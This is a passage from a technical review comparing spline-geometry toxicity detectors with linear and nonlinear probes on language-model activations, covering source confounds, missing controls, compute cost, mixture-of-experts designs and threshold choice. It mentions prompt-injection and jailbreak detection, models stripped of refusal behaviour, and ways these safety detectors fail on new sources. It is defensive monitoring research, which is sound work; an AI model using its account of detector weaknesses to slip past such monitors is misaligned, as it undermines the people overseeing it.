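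Most of the data sets contained only malicious or only harmless texts, so a classifier could infer the label from the source, as it can for Jigsaw comments and Dolly questions in Omni-Toxic. Fomin found that average accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five data sets with a real mixture of labels. So the balanced mixture of labels in Omni-Toxic's Pile documents may not be enough to make a classifier work on new sources.

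The study also tested how well a classifier could tell which data set a text came from. Given the residual stream, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time, where chance would be 5.6%. Given the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a much longer list of mostly inactive features, it was right 96.6% of the time.

Removing information about which data set a text came from didn't help. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the residual stream that best identified the data sets, accuracy on left-out data sets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. This suggests that information about source and malicious intent partly overlaps. The best of seven attempted fixes gained only 0.7 points. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts of this kind cause the drop on left-out data sets, since deleting the 14 most suspicious sparse features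 changed the ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points.

These results concern a different task and a different kind of input, so the drop for spline features could be larger or smaller. But a drop on new sources is likely, because spline features also identify sources almost perfectly, and all the published toxicity scores come from tests in which the training and test texts share their sources.

The earliest layer that Fomin tested was layer 19 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the study has no direct evidence about the first three layers. Average accuracy on left-out data sets was 71.6% at layer 19 and 81.8% at the last layer. Most of the difference came from one data set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, where accuracy was 7.4% at layer 19 and 63.1% at the last layer. This suggests that detectors that stop at an early layer may do worse, at least on attacks that depend on context.

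Omni-Toxic has only two sources of toxic text, so a test of this kind is easy to set up. A researcher could train on the Pile documents and test on the Jigsaw comments, then do the reverse. It would also be useful to leave out one part of the Pile, such as all legal documents in both versions.

### What the first layers can detect

A detector that works from three layers may mostly be detecting words. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a language model make a toxicity probe work. They trained linear probes on ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites of the same content, so neither topic nor source separates the two classes. They used 5,000 texts of each kind, none longer than 60 tokens. The probe at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B classified 90.0% of texts correctly.

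They then replaced the model's MLP blocks with a substitute made of sparse features, which are easier to interpret. They recorded which features were active on 100 texts and used this to predict the probe's margin, which is how far its score was from the threshold between toxic and clean. The predicted and actual margins had a rank correlation above 0.66 at every layer, reaching 0.86 at layer 10.

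Most of the signal came from two features in the first layer. One is active on insults about a person's mental capacity, the other on strong expletives and slurs. Each was active in roughly half of the texts, and the predicted margin shifted by more than 17 points when either was. A large part of what a late-layer probe measures is therefore already available in the first layer, and that part mostly reflects vocabulary.

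The feature for expletives and slurs is not specific to toxicity. It was also present in 87 of 100 film reviews, with nearly the same strength in positive and negative ones. Palit and colleagues think it reflects the reviews' evaluative style there. They also caution that probes can capture style instead of the concept they're meant to detect.

Spline features should be closest to word statistics in the first layer. The input to the first MLP block is the token's starting vector plus the output of one attention block. If that attention block added nothing, a given token would open the same share of gates in every text. The mean share would then be a weighted sum of token frequencies, with one fixed weight per token, and the maximum would depend only on the token that opens the largest share. Attention adds some context, and later layers add more, but three layers can add only a limited amount.

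This fits the three-layer classifier's good results on Jigsaw comments, many of which contain explicit abuse. Its results on the hidden ToxiGen sentences are harder to explain. Many of those sentences contain no slurs or expletives, yet the classifier ranks an altered document above an unaltered one at least 81% of the time, if the earlier calculation is right. Something other than swear words must be responsible, perhaps the names of social groups, the style of machine-written prose, the break in the document or some early trace of hateful meaning. The harmless ToxiGen sentences would help here too, because they share all of these except the hateful meaning.

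The evidence from Palit and colleagues is indirect because their probes use a learned direction in the residual stream, whereas spline features record only how many gates are open and how close the nearest hyperplane is. A slur affects the spline features only if it changes that number or distance.

### Controls for words, length and training

Balestriero and colleagues compare their method with other trained toxicity classifiers, but they omit three easy controls that use simpler inputs and would show what the spline features add.

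One baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, trained and tested on the same texts without a language model. If it scored close to 99% on Omni-Toxic, the spline features would have compressed information already present in the wording. That might still be convenient, but it wouldn't reveal anything about how a language model represents toxicity. The baseline would be most informative on the pairs of altered and unaltered documents, where it has to detect one short sentence among hundreds of other words.

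Text length also needs a control, because length affects the features and comments and questions tend to be much shorter than Pile documents. A classifier given only the token count would show how much of the score could come from length alone. Length should matter less for the altered documents, since the inserted sentence adds only a few tokens.

The most revealing control would be to compute the same features in a model with random weights. A random layer also divides its input space into regions, and each token falls into one of them. With 11,008 random gates, the share of open gates would stay close to 50%, varying by about half a percentage point between tokens. These small differences would still depend on the tokens in the text, so a classifier could use them as a rough indicator of its vocabulary. If features from a random model worked nearly as well, the scores would depend little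 on what the language model learned in training.

A variant would keep the trained model but replace only the `gate_proj` matrix used for the features with a random one, so that the hyperplanes change and the token vectors stay the same. If the scores did not change, the useful information would be in the residual stream, and the particular regions of the trained MLP layer, which are the reason for using spline theory, would add nothing.

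## How do the features compare with linear probes on the residual stream?

*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* compares the spline features with six ready-made toxicity classifiers and, on the Jigsaw comments, with the best entry in the original competition. It doesn't compare them with a linear probe, which here would be a linear classifier trained on the token vectors in the language model's residual stream. Its results therefore don't show whether the seven spline features per layer detect toxicity better or worse than the vectors they are computed from.

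Spline features contain no information that the token vectors lack, but they keep some that a linear probe loses when it averages those vectors over a text. The studies below give only indirect evidence on whether this information helps detect toxicity, because none of them tests spline features.

### The objection to learned classifiers

Balestriero and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding classifiers trained on embeddings, their word for the token vectors. Such classifiers need labels, which can be noisy and expensive. The user also has to know which layer's vectors to use, and this gets harder as models grow.

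Neither spline features nor token vectors require labels to compute. Labels are needed to train a classifier on either, and every spline score reported so far comes from a classifier trained on labelled texts. Balestriero and colleagues use self-training when most labels are missing, and it would work the same way on token vectors.

Using fewer inputs could still reduce the number of labels needed. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights and a constant can separate any 4,097 texts, however they are labeled, if their vectors are affinely independent. With 224 features, the limit is 225 texts. A probe with 4,096 weights can therefore fit a few hundred labels without learning anything useful, so it needs a penalty on large weights or a simple fitting rule.

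In practice, probes work with few labels. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The simplest fitting method stopped improving at 50 of each.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained a separate probe at every layer of several models to detect malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. The best layer was the 2nd of 32 in one model and the 92nd of 93 in another. Finding the best layer takes little compute once the vectors are saved, because it only requires training one probe per layer and keeping the one that does best on separate labelled texts. Llorente-Saguer used 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to choose the layer.

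The logistic regression on all 224 spline features chooses layers automatically, using the labels to learn how much weight to give each one. A linear probe could do the same with residual stream vectors from all layers, but it would have to fit 131,072 weights. The three-layer spline classifier requires choosing layers again.

### How a linear probe works

A probe usually takes its input from one layer, which gives one vector per token. The classifier needs one vector for the whole text, so the token vectors have to be pooled. Mean pooling averages each coordinate over the tokens, and max pooling takes each coordinate's largest value over the tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, which can contain information about the whole text because attention draws on the earlier tokens.

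For a text with the token vectors (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, −1), mean pooling gives (2, 1), max pooling gives (3, 4) and last-token pooling gives (2, −1).

The probe then computes a weighted sum, as the logistic regression on spline features does, but with the coordinates of the pooled vector $z$ in place of the 224 features:

$$s = w_0 + w \cdot z$$

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use this form with mean pooling to detect harmful prompts.

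There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression adjusts them until the labelled texts get probabilities close to their labels. The other way is to average the pooled vectors of each class and subtract:

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{toxic}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{toxic}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Computing this difference of class means requires no search. Llorente-Saguer notes that it is the classical Fisher discriminant, a standard way of separating two groups, if both classes spread out equally in all directions. Otherwise logistic regression can do better. Suppose the toxic texts average (3, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference, (2, 1), gives the second coordinate half the weight of the first, even if the second varies a lot between texts for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Logistic regression can learn to reduce that weight.

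The direction a linear probe finds depends on the samples it is trained on. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten toxicity probes at the same layer of the same model, each on a different set of 500 samples. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

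Llorente-Saguer found that the direction also depends on how activations are pooled. At the same layer, a direction from max pooling and one from last-token pooling were 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.90 on activations pooled the other way. A high ROC-AUC therefore shows that a probe can detect harm from the activations, but not that it has found the direction the model uses to represent harm.

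### What the features can and cannot add

Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the normalised token vectors that enter a layer's MLP block. Every spline feature of that layer is a function of these vectors, so two texts with the same vectors always have the same features. In information theory, this means that the features cannot say more about the label $Y$ than the vectors do:

$$I(Y;\, f_1, \dots, f_7) \le I(Y;\, x_1, \dots, x_T)$$

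where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With unlimited data and an unlimited classifier, the features could never win.

That conclusion is weak, because the token vectors are computed from the text and contain no information that the text doesn't. The more important question is how easily a simple classifier can extract the information from a limited number of examples. Features can do better than a pooled vector here, since pooling also discards information.

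Consider a layer with two gates whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three texts of two tokens each:

| Text | Token vectors | Mean vector | Shares of open gates | Boundary distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| C | (1, −1), (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |

Neither the spline features nor the mean-pooled residual vector can be computed from the other. A mean-pooled probe gives A and B the same score whatever its weights are, but the spline features distinguish them, since the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the shares are 0, 1 and 0.71 for A and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for B. B and C have the same seven spline features but different mean vectors, so a probe can separate them.

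The seven features differ in how much they could add to a mean-pooled probe. Feature 1, the mean share of open gates, probably adds little. If gate rows pointed in random directions and token vectors varied equally in all directions, a linear function of a token's vector would explain 2/π, or about 64%, of the variation in the token's share of open gates. The mean of a linear function over tokens is the same function of the mean vector, so a probe on the mean vector could reproduce most of feature 1.

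The boundary distance is quite different from a linear probe. Multiplying every token vector by −1 leaves each distance unchanged, because the distance depends on the absolute value of the pre-activation, but it reverses the sign of the probe's weighted sum. If each token vector were as likely as its negative, no linear function would correlate with the boundary distance. Real token vectors aren't that symmetrical, but features 5 to 7 still measure something that a linear probe is badly suited to detect. Whether it is related to toxicity is unknown.

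Features 2 to 4 describe how much the tokens differ from one another, which the mean vector discards. This could help detect a hateful sentence in a long document, because one sentence hardly changes an average but can noticeably shift the minimum or maximum share. However, max pooling also picks up such short passages, and it does so for each of 4,096 coordinates.

The spline method uses far fewer numbers per layer than a linear probe. In Llama-2-7B, each token's residual stream vector has 4,096 numbers, while each layer has seven spline features. A linear probe on one layer has about 18 times as many weights as the spline classifier on all 32 layers.

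### Probe results for harmful and toxic text

Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They came from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), each in three versions: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The harmful training prompts were direct requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set. With max pooling, the difference of class means reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.975. Adjusting that direction to rank more pairs correctly raised the average to 0.982. Removing the tendency to refuse changed the score by at most 0.003.

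The directions also worked on harmful prompts from two benchmarks left out of the training data. Against the Alpaca instructions, the average was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench. This is a stronger test than any in the spline paper, where training and test texts share their sources, although the harmless prompts here came from the same collection as in training.

In the experiment, all the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation mark scored above 0.99, higher than the probe. Llorente-Saguer avoided a serious error by removing the punctuation before fitting anything. No one has published a comparable check for surface cues in Omni-Toxic.

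The probe did not beat the best dedicated classifiers on the same prompts. Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion), language models trained to recognise harmful content, scored 0.994 and 0.998. ShieldGemma (9 billion) scored 0.939. These results make the spline classifier's 17-point lead over the six classifiers it was compared with less impressive, because those six were much smaller and mostly trained on short comments.

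Wehner and Fritz studied toxicity in a model's own replies. They asked Gemma-3-1B to respond to toxic comments from the Civil Comments data set, averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, and fitted a logistic regression. The labels came from an existing toxicity classifier, so a high score means that the probe agrees with that classifier, including where the classifier is wrong.

The probe scores that Wehner and Fritz published come from models after further training. After ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, probes trained beforehand on separate data scored 0.957. After training the model to prefer replies that the text classifier rated less toxic, the same kind of probe scored 0.866, and new probes trained from scratch scored 0.770. Each condition was run only once, and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy. Still, detectors built on activations, including those that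 use spline features, may need refitting whenever the model changes.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer MLP on the last token's vector at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, like those of Llama-2-7B. The MLP's F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts flagged), was 99.1% on a subset of WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0.

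Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information in the model is linearly separable, but their experiment doesn't show this, because their classifier is nonlinear and has 12.6 million parameters, about 56,000 times as many as the logistic regression on spline features. They also copied the scores of the guard models they compare against from other papers instead of running those models.

MULI, an older detector described in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), uses the model's output instead of its inner layers. It applies logistic regression with mostly zero weights to the logits for the first token of the reply, which are the raw scores the model gives every possible first token. A model that is about to refuse tends to give high scores to words such as "Sorry", so the logits can reveal a toxic prompt even if the model ends up answering it.

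MULI is a close relative of a linear probe. The model computes its logits by multiplying the final normalised vector $x$ by an output matrix $U$. A linear classifier with weights $v$ on the raw logits therefore computes

$$v \cdot (Ux) = (U^{\top} v) \cdot x$$

which is a linear probe on the last token at the last layer, with weights $U^{\top}v$. MULI's main restriction is that only a few words of the vocabulary get any weight.

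### Do nonlinear probes do better than linear ones?

Spline features are nonlinear, so it would help their case if nonlinear probes clearly beat linear ones. The evidence for that is weak.

Oldfield and colleagues compared several kinds of probe on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them deliberately disguised. The bilinear probe sums weighted products of pairs of coordinates, and the polynomial probe uses products of up to five coordinates. Each figure is the test-set F1 score in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

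| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The largest gain over the linear probe is 1.5 points, and the polynomial probe gains about 0.9 points on average. With only 1,700 test prompts, each score is uncertain by roughly a point.

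Dong and colleagues found the opposite ordering when predicting whether the latest material an AI agent had retrieved contained hidden instructions. They tested the probes on kinds of tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were absent from training. Averaged over four layers, the linear probe scored a ROC-AUC of 0.964, while an MLP with skip connections scored 0.897. A plain MLP scored at most 0.947 at any of the four layers, just below the linear probe's lowest score of 0.948. Giving the linear probe three neighbouring layers instead of one lowered its average to 0.956.

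The difference may arise because a flexible classifier learns more about the sources in its training data, which helps only if the test data come from the same sources. If so, the boosted trees that reached 99.88% on Jigsaw might lose more than logistic regression would on comments from another website.

However, neither study tests the kind of nonlinearity that spline features use. Oldfield and colleagues averaged over the tokens before applying the nonlinear classifier. Texts A and B in the earlier example have the same mean vector, so no classifier on that vector can tell them apart. Spline features count each token's open gates before pooling, so a small gain from an MLP on pooled vectors doesn't mean that the gain from spline features would also be small.

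Llorente-Saguer reports that in the three Qwen2.5 models, ordinary probes scored below 0.80 at layers 2 to 20, while a method that ranks prompts by the angle between their pooled vector and a learned direction stayed above 0.95. Ranking by angle is the same as dividing each vector by its length and then ranking by a weighted sum, so the angle method is a linear probe on rescaled vectors. Much of the gap may come from the rescaling alone. The gates in an MLP layer also take normalised vectors as input, so spline features could beat a probe on raw vectors just because of the normalisation.

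### Other small summaries of each layer

The closest parallel to spline features comes from research on hallucination, in which a language model gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by its source material. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises each layer with three numbers.

They pass the layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream separately through the model's own final normalisation and output matrix, as if each were the last layer's output. This gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. They then compute the entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is low if one word has most of the probability and high if the probability is spread over many words. With four possible words, probabilities of 25% each give an entropy of 1.39, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17.

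This yields between 84 and 126 numbers per text, depending on the model's depth. Yang and colleagues trained a small MLP on them and compared it with six other detectors on the same examples and splits, using three models and four question-answering data sets. The entropies scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data set. SAPLMA, which trains an MLP on the full activations from selected layers, scored highest in the other. Across the 12 combinations, the published ROC-AUC scores average about 0.91 for the entropies and 0.77 for SAPLMA.

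The advantage grew when training and test data came from different data sets, with the entropies averaging 0.848 and SAPLMA 0.678. A few well-chosen numbers per layer worked better than thousands of raw activations and carried over better to new data, which supports the idea behind spline features.

Yang and colleagues included some controls that the toxicity experiments lack. To test whether the detector benefited merely from having more inputs, they gave a linear classifier three copies of the residual stream's entropy, and it scored almost the same as with one copy. Using the entropies of all three vectors instead raised the average score from 0.814 to 0.878, so the other two vectors added information.

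The parallel is limited. Entropy measures uncertainty, and there is an obvious reason why a model might be uncertain when it makes something up, but no comparable reason why toxic text should open more or fewer gates. The comparison also omits the most important baseline for spline features, a carefully tuned linear probe at the best layer for each model.

The closest evidence for toxicity comes from *Redefining Experts*, which found that signals combined across a whole layer are more reliable than single neurons. Spline features and linear probes both combine signals across a layer, so this finding favours both over single neurons but doesn't show which of the two is better.

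### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked

It's tempting to line up the best scores and declare a winner:

| Study | What the detector looks for | Model | Input and classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balestriero and colleagues | toxic comments and hidden toxic sentences | Llama-2-7B | 224 spline features, logistic regression | ROC-AUC 99.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer | harmful requests | 12 models up to 1.3B | one layer, max pooling, linear | ROC-AUC 98.2% |
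| Wehner and Fritz | toxicity in the model's replies | Gemma-3-1B | one layer, mean pooling, logistic regression | ROC-AUC 95.7% |
| Oldfield and colleagues | harmful requests, many disguised | four models, 3B to 30B | one layer, mean pooling, linear | F1 83.2–88.0% |
| Khatri and colleagues | harmful prompts and replies | Llama-3.1-8B | last layer, last token, MLP | F1 82.7–99.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | hallucinated answers | three models, 7B to 9B | 84–126 entropies, MLP | ROC-AUC 81.0–94.3% |

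The choice of data set often affects the score more than the choice of method. Khatri and colleagues used the same model and type of classifier throughout, but their F1 varied by 16 points between data sets. The linear probe that Oldfield and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-27B reached 97.8% on prompts held back from the training data but 88.0% on the official test set. Logistic regression on the spline features of Llama-2-7B scored a ROC-AUC of 99.18% on Omni-Toxic but averaged 91.61% on the Jigsaw comments. These differences are all larger than the gaps between the top rows of the table.

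The two metrics also measure different things, since F1 depends on how common harmful texts are and ROC-AUC does not. A detector that catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 90% if half the texts are harmful. If one text in ten is harmful, only half of the same detector's flags are correct and its F1 drops to 64%.

A request for bomb-making instructions can be polite, and an insult may not request anything, so a probe that is excellent at detecting harmful requests could be mediocre at detecting rude comments. Even the probe results in the table therefore don't show how well a probe would do on Omni-Toxic.

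### A fair test

A fair comparison would use one model and one collection of texts, and compute every kind of input from the same token vectors. These should be the normalised vectors that enter each MLP block, because the gates are computed from them. All inputs should exclude filler tokens and the beginning-of-text marker, and all texts should have the same length limit.

Four inputs would answer most of the open questions. For a model of the size of Llama-2-7B, they are:

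| Input | Numbers per layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spline features | 7 | 224 |
| Mean token vector (the linear probe) | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| How often each gate opens | 11,008 | 352,256 |
| Statistics of random projections | 7 | 224 |

Pooling the full sign pattern gives the frequency with which each gate opens. Feature 1 is the average of these 11,008 frequencies, so a linear classifier on the frequencies can reproduce it by giving every gate the same weight. If the frequencies scored much higher than the spline features, it would matter *which* gates toxic text opens, and the seven averages would lose the most useful part of the geometry.

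The random projections test whether the gates matter. For each layer, this baseline draws two random directions and computes each token's weighted sum along them. For the first direction, it takes the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation over the tokens, as features 1 to 4 do with the share of open gates. For the second, it takes the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the absolute values, as features 5 to 7 do with the boundary distance. This gives seven numbers per layer with the same kind of pooling but no gates. The experimenter should repeat the draw several times, since a single one could do well by chance.

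A rough calculation estimates how well random directions would score without special pooling. Suppose both classes spread equally in all directions and the best probe on one layer scores 98%. Seven random projections of that layer's mean vector would then score about 53%. All 224 projections together would reach about 68% if every layer were equally informative and the noise in different layers were independent. Real token vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual scores could be considerably higher, and the control needs to be run to find out.

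The linear probe should be tuned as carefully as the spline classifier. The experimenter should put each set of features on a common scale, and choose the layer and the penalty on large weights using a validation set separate from the test set. The experimenter should also train both a logistic regression and boosted trees on each set of features, so that a better classifier isn't mistaken for better features. The probe should be tried with max pooling as well as mean pooling, because max pooling might close the gap with the spline features on hidden sentences.

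The comparison should include the controls from the previous section, such as harmless inserted sentences, word counts and left-out sources, and keep both versions of each document on the same side of the split. A test set of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless texts is large enough to detect a difference of a point or two between methods, since a ROC-AUC of 98% would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The comparison should also include how many toxic texts each method catches at a low rate of false alarms.

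The most direct way to test whether the features add anything to a probe is to train a classifier on the probe's score together with the 224 spline features, using texts that the probe didn't train on, and compare it with the probe alone. If the combined classifier does clearly better, the features bring out information that the probe misses. If it doesn't, but the spline features match the probe on their own, their benefit is compactness. If the random projections match the spline features, that benefit doesn't depend on spline theory, and any seven statistics computed before pooling would work as well.

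## What would it take to run such a detector on a current model?

On a model with the same MLP design as Llama, the code for the features needs almost no changes and adds little computation. Mixture-of-experts models need new definitions of the features. On any model, choosing the threshold above which the detector flags text is harder than computing the features, and the published tests help little because they report only ROC-AUC.

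### What the detector costs to run

Balestriero and colleagues report these average times per text:

| Detector | Time per text |
|---|---|
| All layers, Llama-2-7B | 0.061 s |
| All layers, Mistral-7B | 0.066 s |
| All layers, Llama-2-70B | 0.22 s |
| First three layers, either 7B model | 0.005–0.006 s |
| First three layers, Llama-2-70B | 0.008 s |
| The six existing toxicity classifiers | 0.005–0.017 s |

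The timings are reported without the hardware, text length or batch size. They probably include running the language model, though this isn't specified. A 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly 14 trillion arithmetic operations to process 1,024 tokens, which would take a data-centre GPU of that period around a tenth of a second, and many of the test texts were much shorter. Computing the statistics takes only a few operations for each of the 361 million pre-activations, several thousand times less work than running the model.

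Pasting in the published code without editing the rest of the MLP block loses some of this advantage, because the block already multiplies the token vectors by `gate_proj` and the first line of the listing does it again. The `gate_proj` matrices hold about a fifth of Llama-2-7B's parameters, so repeating the multiplication in every layer adds roughly 20% to the model's arithmetic. Reusing the first result avoids this. The lengths of the matrix rows need to be computed only once per model.

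The three-layer version makes sense for a detector that runs on its own. It needs only about a ninth of Llama-2-7B's parameters, and it was as fast as the small existing classifiers. But if the same model is about to answer the prompt, it will compute all 32 layers anyway, so stopping the detector after three layers saves almost no compute and lowers ROC-AUC on Omni-Toxic by 4.5 points. The only saving comes from prompts that the operator rejects before the remaining layers run.

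Three layers may also be too few on newer models. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) looked for the layers whose activations differ most between toxic and non-toxic text. The MLP layers with the largest differences were near the start of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, but were layers 19 to 23 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Toxicity may still be easy to detect in layers with smaller differences, so a detector on the early layers might work on the second model, but it would need testing.

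The features suit a model that is already running because the server can update the values behind them as tokens arrive. For each layer, it keeps the sum, sum of squares, minimum and maximum of the shares of open gates, and the sum, sum of squares and minimum of the boundary distances. All seven features can be computed from these seven values and a token count. A server that caches its work on a shared opening, such as a long system prompt, can store the values with the cache.

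All of this requires access to the model's internal activations. The company that serves a model has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model. Customers who use a model through an API usually receive only text. They could run a small open model on the same prompts and compute the features there, but that detector would be an alternative to dedicated safety classifiers such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which the spline paper did not test.

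### Other MLP designs

Many current models use the same kind of MLP block as Llama 2. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for the MLP blocks of Llama and Qwen models, so the listing should run on these models unchanged. The listing also works for GeGLU, the variant in Google's Gemma models, which replaces SiLU with GELU but keeps the same hyperplanes.

Many older GELU models have no second projection but add a constant $b_k$ to each weighted sum. The boundary distance becomes

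$$d_t = \min_k \frac{|w_k\cdot x_t + b_k|}{\lVert w_k\rVert}$$

PyTorch's linear layer adds the constant automatically, so only the name of the matrix changes in the code, but the geometry changes more. If the gate from the earlier example, with the row (3, 4), has the constant −5, the token (2, 1) has a pre-activation of 5 instead of 10, and its distance to the hyperplane is 1 instead of 2. Regions are no longer cones, and some can be bounded, so even computing the share of open gates correctly requires the model's exact normalisation.

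### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with several smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process it. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) describes a typical setting in which the top two experts run and their router weights add up to 1. DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 use mixture-of-experts layers.

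Once the router has chosen the experts for a token, the layer behaves like an ordinary feed-forward network made of those experts, as *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) points out, so one option is to count only their gates. Suppose a layer has eight experts with 1,000 gates each. A token goes to two of them, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and opens 400 gates in the first and 500 in the second.

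| Definition of the share | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| gates of the active experts | 900 / 2,000 | 45% |
| all gates, counting unused experts as closed | 900 / 8,000 | 11.25% |
| active experts, weighted by the router | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% | 43% |

If every token uses two experts, the second number is always a quarter of the first, so a classifier can use either. The third contains different information because it depends on how much each expert contributes to the output. None of the three shows which experts ran. If some experts usually open 60% of their gates and others 30%, the share of open gates would mostly reflect which experts the router chose. Recording how often each expert runs over the text would separate the router's choices from the gate activity within each expert, and would add eight numbers per layer.

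The router also adds boundaries of its own. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) notes that choosing the top experts amounts to a finite number of comparisons between scores, each of which divides the input space in two. If the score of expert $e$ is $r_e\cdot x$ and $S$ is the set of chosen experts, the distance to the nearest point where the choice changes is

$$\min_{i\in S,\; j\notin S} \frac{(r_i-r_j)\cdot x}{\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert}$$

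For example, take two experts with router rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), where only the one with the higher score runs. The token (3, 2) has scores of 3 and 2, and it lies 0.71 from the boundary where the two scores are equal.

Routing boundaries should have their own feature. The layer's output can jump when a token crosses one, because a different expert takes over, whereas it changes gradually when the token crosses a gate's hyperplane. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) treats this discontinuity as one of the main difficulties in analysing mixture-of-experts layers. With two of eight experts active, there are only 12 routing comparisons but 2,000 active gates, so a single minimum distance over both would nearly always come from a gate.

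### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of spline features on a model newer than Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. The original paper used one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8×7B, but only in its experiment on bypassing safety training.

The closest recent work uses the same pre-activations but keeps track of which gates they belong to. Zhao and colleagues recorded the outputs of the gate matrix and the second projection at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 ordinary prompts. They trained a logistic regression on the rows that best separated the two groups, and used it to decide when to apply their defence. On Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B they used up to 2,500 rows, a small fraction of the total. The full defence cut the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks to 2% or less.

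That result doesn't measure the detector on its own. Its harmful and ordinary prompts also came from different collections, so it has the same source confound as Omni-Toxic. But Zhao and colleagues report that the two groups differed statistically on almost every row, so it is plausible that a summary of a whole layer could detect harmful prompts on newer models. Their finding doesn't show that the *number* of open gates changes.

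There is also some evidence that compact summaries work on newer models. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) describes each text by its margins at different layers, which are its positions relative to a classifier's boundary. On the BeaverTails benchmark, which was left out of training, it averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.763 over nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models, close to the 0.767 of a linear classifier on several layers and above the 0.754 of the best single-layer probe. All three scores are far below those that spline features reached on familiar sources.

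### Choosing a threshold

An operator needs to know what share of harmful texts the detector catches at a false-alarm rate that users and moderators can tolerate. The usual measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The operator sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of harmless texts trigger an alarm, then measures the share of harmful texts that trigger one.

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 prompts, 1% of which are harmful. If it catches 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 30 of the 100 harmful prompts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in four is correct. These rates are realistic, since Llorente-Saguer measured 30% for ShieldGemma, whose ROC-AUC was 0.94.

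The toxicity paper gives no such figures, and its ROC-AUCs don't determine them. A rough estimate is possible if the scores of toxic and harmless texts follow bell curves with the same spread:

| Test of the Llama-2-7B classifier | ROC-AUC | Estimated share caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Toxic without clean Jigsaw comments | 99.18% | 86% |
| Omni-Toxic with clean Jigsaw comments | 89.80% | 30% |

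The same formula predicts 45% for ShieldGemma, but the measured figure is 30%, so these estimates could be quite far off. Still, they suggest that the spline classifier would perform about as well as in the worked example when harmless comments come from the same source as toxic ones. Recent probe studies often report the true-positive rate directly. For example, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports it at a 1% false-positive rate.

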